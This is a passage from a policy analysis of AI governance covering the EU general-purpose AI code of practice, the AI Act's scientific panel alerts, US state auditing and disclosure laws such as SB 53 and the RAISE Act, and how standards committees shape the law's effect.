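The EU used a different method for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act called for a code of practice, and the Commission appointed independent experts as chairs to lead the drafting. They included Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the two international AI panels, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Model developers also had workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend.

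The chairs published a first draft in November 2024 and the final code in July 2025, about two months late. Early drafts required every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final list omits it and has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Companies must still consider whether a model creates other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights, but civil society groups had wanted discrimination to stay on the list. The chairs also dropped most of the performance indicators in earlier drafts after companies complained that the code was too burdensome.

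The chairs kept a requirement for outside testing despite public criticism from Google. A signatory must have independent evaluators test its riskiest models unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The first exception could become large if developers interpret "similar" generously. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

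The final list closely matches the AI safety community's concerns, which fits the network view. But leading developers already covered several of the same risks in their own safety policies, so keeping those risks on the list required less of them than keeping discrimination. The drafts alone can't show which explanation matters more.

Experts are still working out what the code means. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* examined a commitment that requires developers to define who oversees, owns and monitors risks, and who provides assurance. The commitment runs to a few paragraphs, and the report adds a detailed checklist based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries. If the AI Office accepts the report's interpretation, experts who had no part in the vote on the AI Act may affect how large companies organise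 their staff.

The code has a weaker legal position than a harmonised standard because signing it brings no presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on general-purpose models. The process that produced EN 18286 has therefore not begun for the most capable AI systems.

### The scientific panel's alerts

The AI Act also gives experts a formal way to start an investigation. The Commission can appoint a scientific panel of up to 60 people, who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. It can do the same if it thinks a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, which would give the developer extra duties.

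After an alert from the panel, the AI Office may demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model, and it can appoint panel members to help. A company that refuses access risks a fine. Evaluators such as METR have never had that kind of legal backing, so a developer can decline to invite them. But the panel can only start the process. The Commission decides whether to investigate, so an official who finds an alert inconvenient can choose to do little about it.

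The panel doesn't appear to have issued a public alert by the end of November 2026. The Act doesn't require it to publish alerts, so it may have sent one privately. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for these models also began only in August 2026. The July break-in at Hugging Face would have been a natural occasion for an alert. If another serious incident passes without one, it will be fair to ask whether the panel lacks information, agreement or confidence that anyone would act.

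### Auditors in American state law

American states have made more progress on disclosure than on audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. A developer that used none can comply by saying so, so there is no need for the law to define who is qualified. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely and doesn't require developers to hire an auditor either. But it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and that office could build expertise that remains after a governor loses interest.

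Two other Californian bills concern auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm. This resembles the European presumption of conformity and creates a similar temptation for developers, who would prefer the least demanding certifier. AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, addresses trust in auditors. It would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report misconduct, but it wouldn't require any developer to commission an audit.

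Illinois's SB 315 addresses outside audits of developers. The effect of any audit law depends heavily on how legislators define independence. METR accepts free computing credits from AI companies, and Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic. A strict definition could exclude both from a field that already has few qualified evaluators, while a loose one could let a developer choose a consulting firm that hopes to sell it other services. Legislators also have to decide who receives the results and what happens if they are bad. If only the developer reads the audit and it does not have to respond, the auditor gains a secure source of fees but little influence.

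### What has lasted so far

The duties in the AI Act have survived a strong push for deregulation, though companies now have 12 or 16 more months to prepare for those covering high-risk systems. The British and American institutes lost parts of their mandates in much less time and without a vote. Law seems to protect experts' work better than a minister's goodwill does, at least over the two years since the Act came into force.

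But it has protected the text more than the influence of the people who wanted it. Legislators imposed the duty to run a quality management system, JTC 21 decided what that system should contain, and the Commission decided whether that was good enough. Anyone who wants to change what the system should contain now has to persuade the committee or the Commission. The critics are right that this favours organisations with staff to spare, but the dispute over 42001 shows that they can still lose when a public authority has the final say and is willing to use it.

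Much of the European system is untested. EN 18286 supports a presumption of compliance with a duty that won't apply until December 2027. No court has had to decide what happens when a provider follows the standard and its system discriminates anyway. If judges treated following the standard as a complete defense, the JTC 21 committee would in practice have decided how much protection people get. If they looked beyond compliance with the standard, companies would have less reason to care who sits on the committee.

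The rules for the committees may also change. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to make standard-setting faster and more open, with easier access for small firms, according to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). It would cut the average time for a standard from about six years to four, which is still a long time in AI. METR's time horizon for leading models grew from minutes to hours in the three years after GPT-4's release, so a committee could finish a standard after the systems it covers are no longer sold.

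A harder test will come in autumn 2027. If most of the standards are still missing and legislators postpone the duties again, companies will have learned that a slow committee can delay a law repeatedly. If the duties take effect on time, with or without the standards, the experts who wanted those duties in the Act will have a much better claim to lasting influence.
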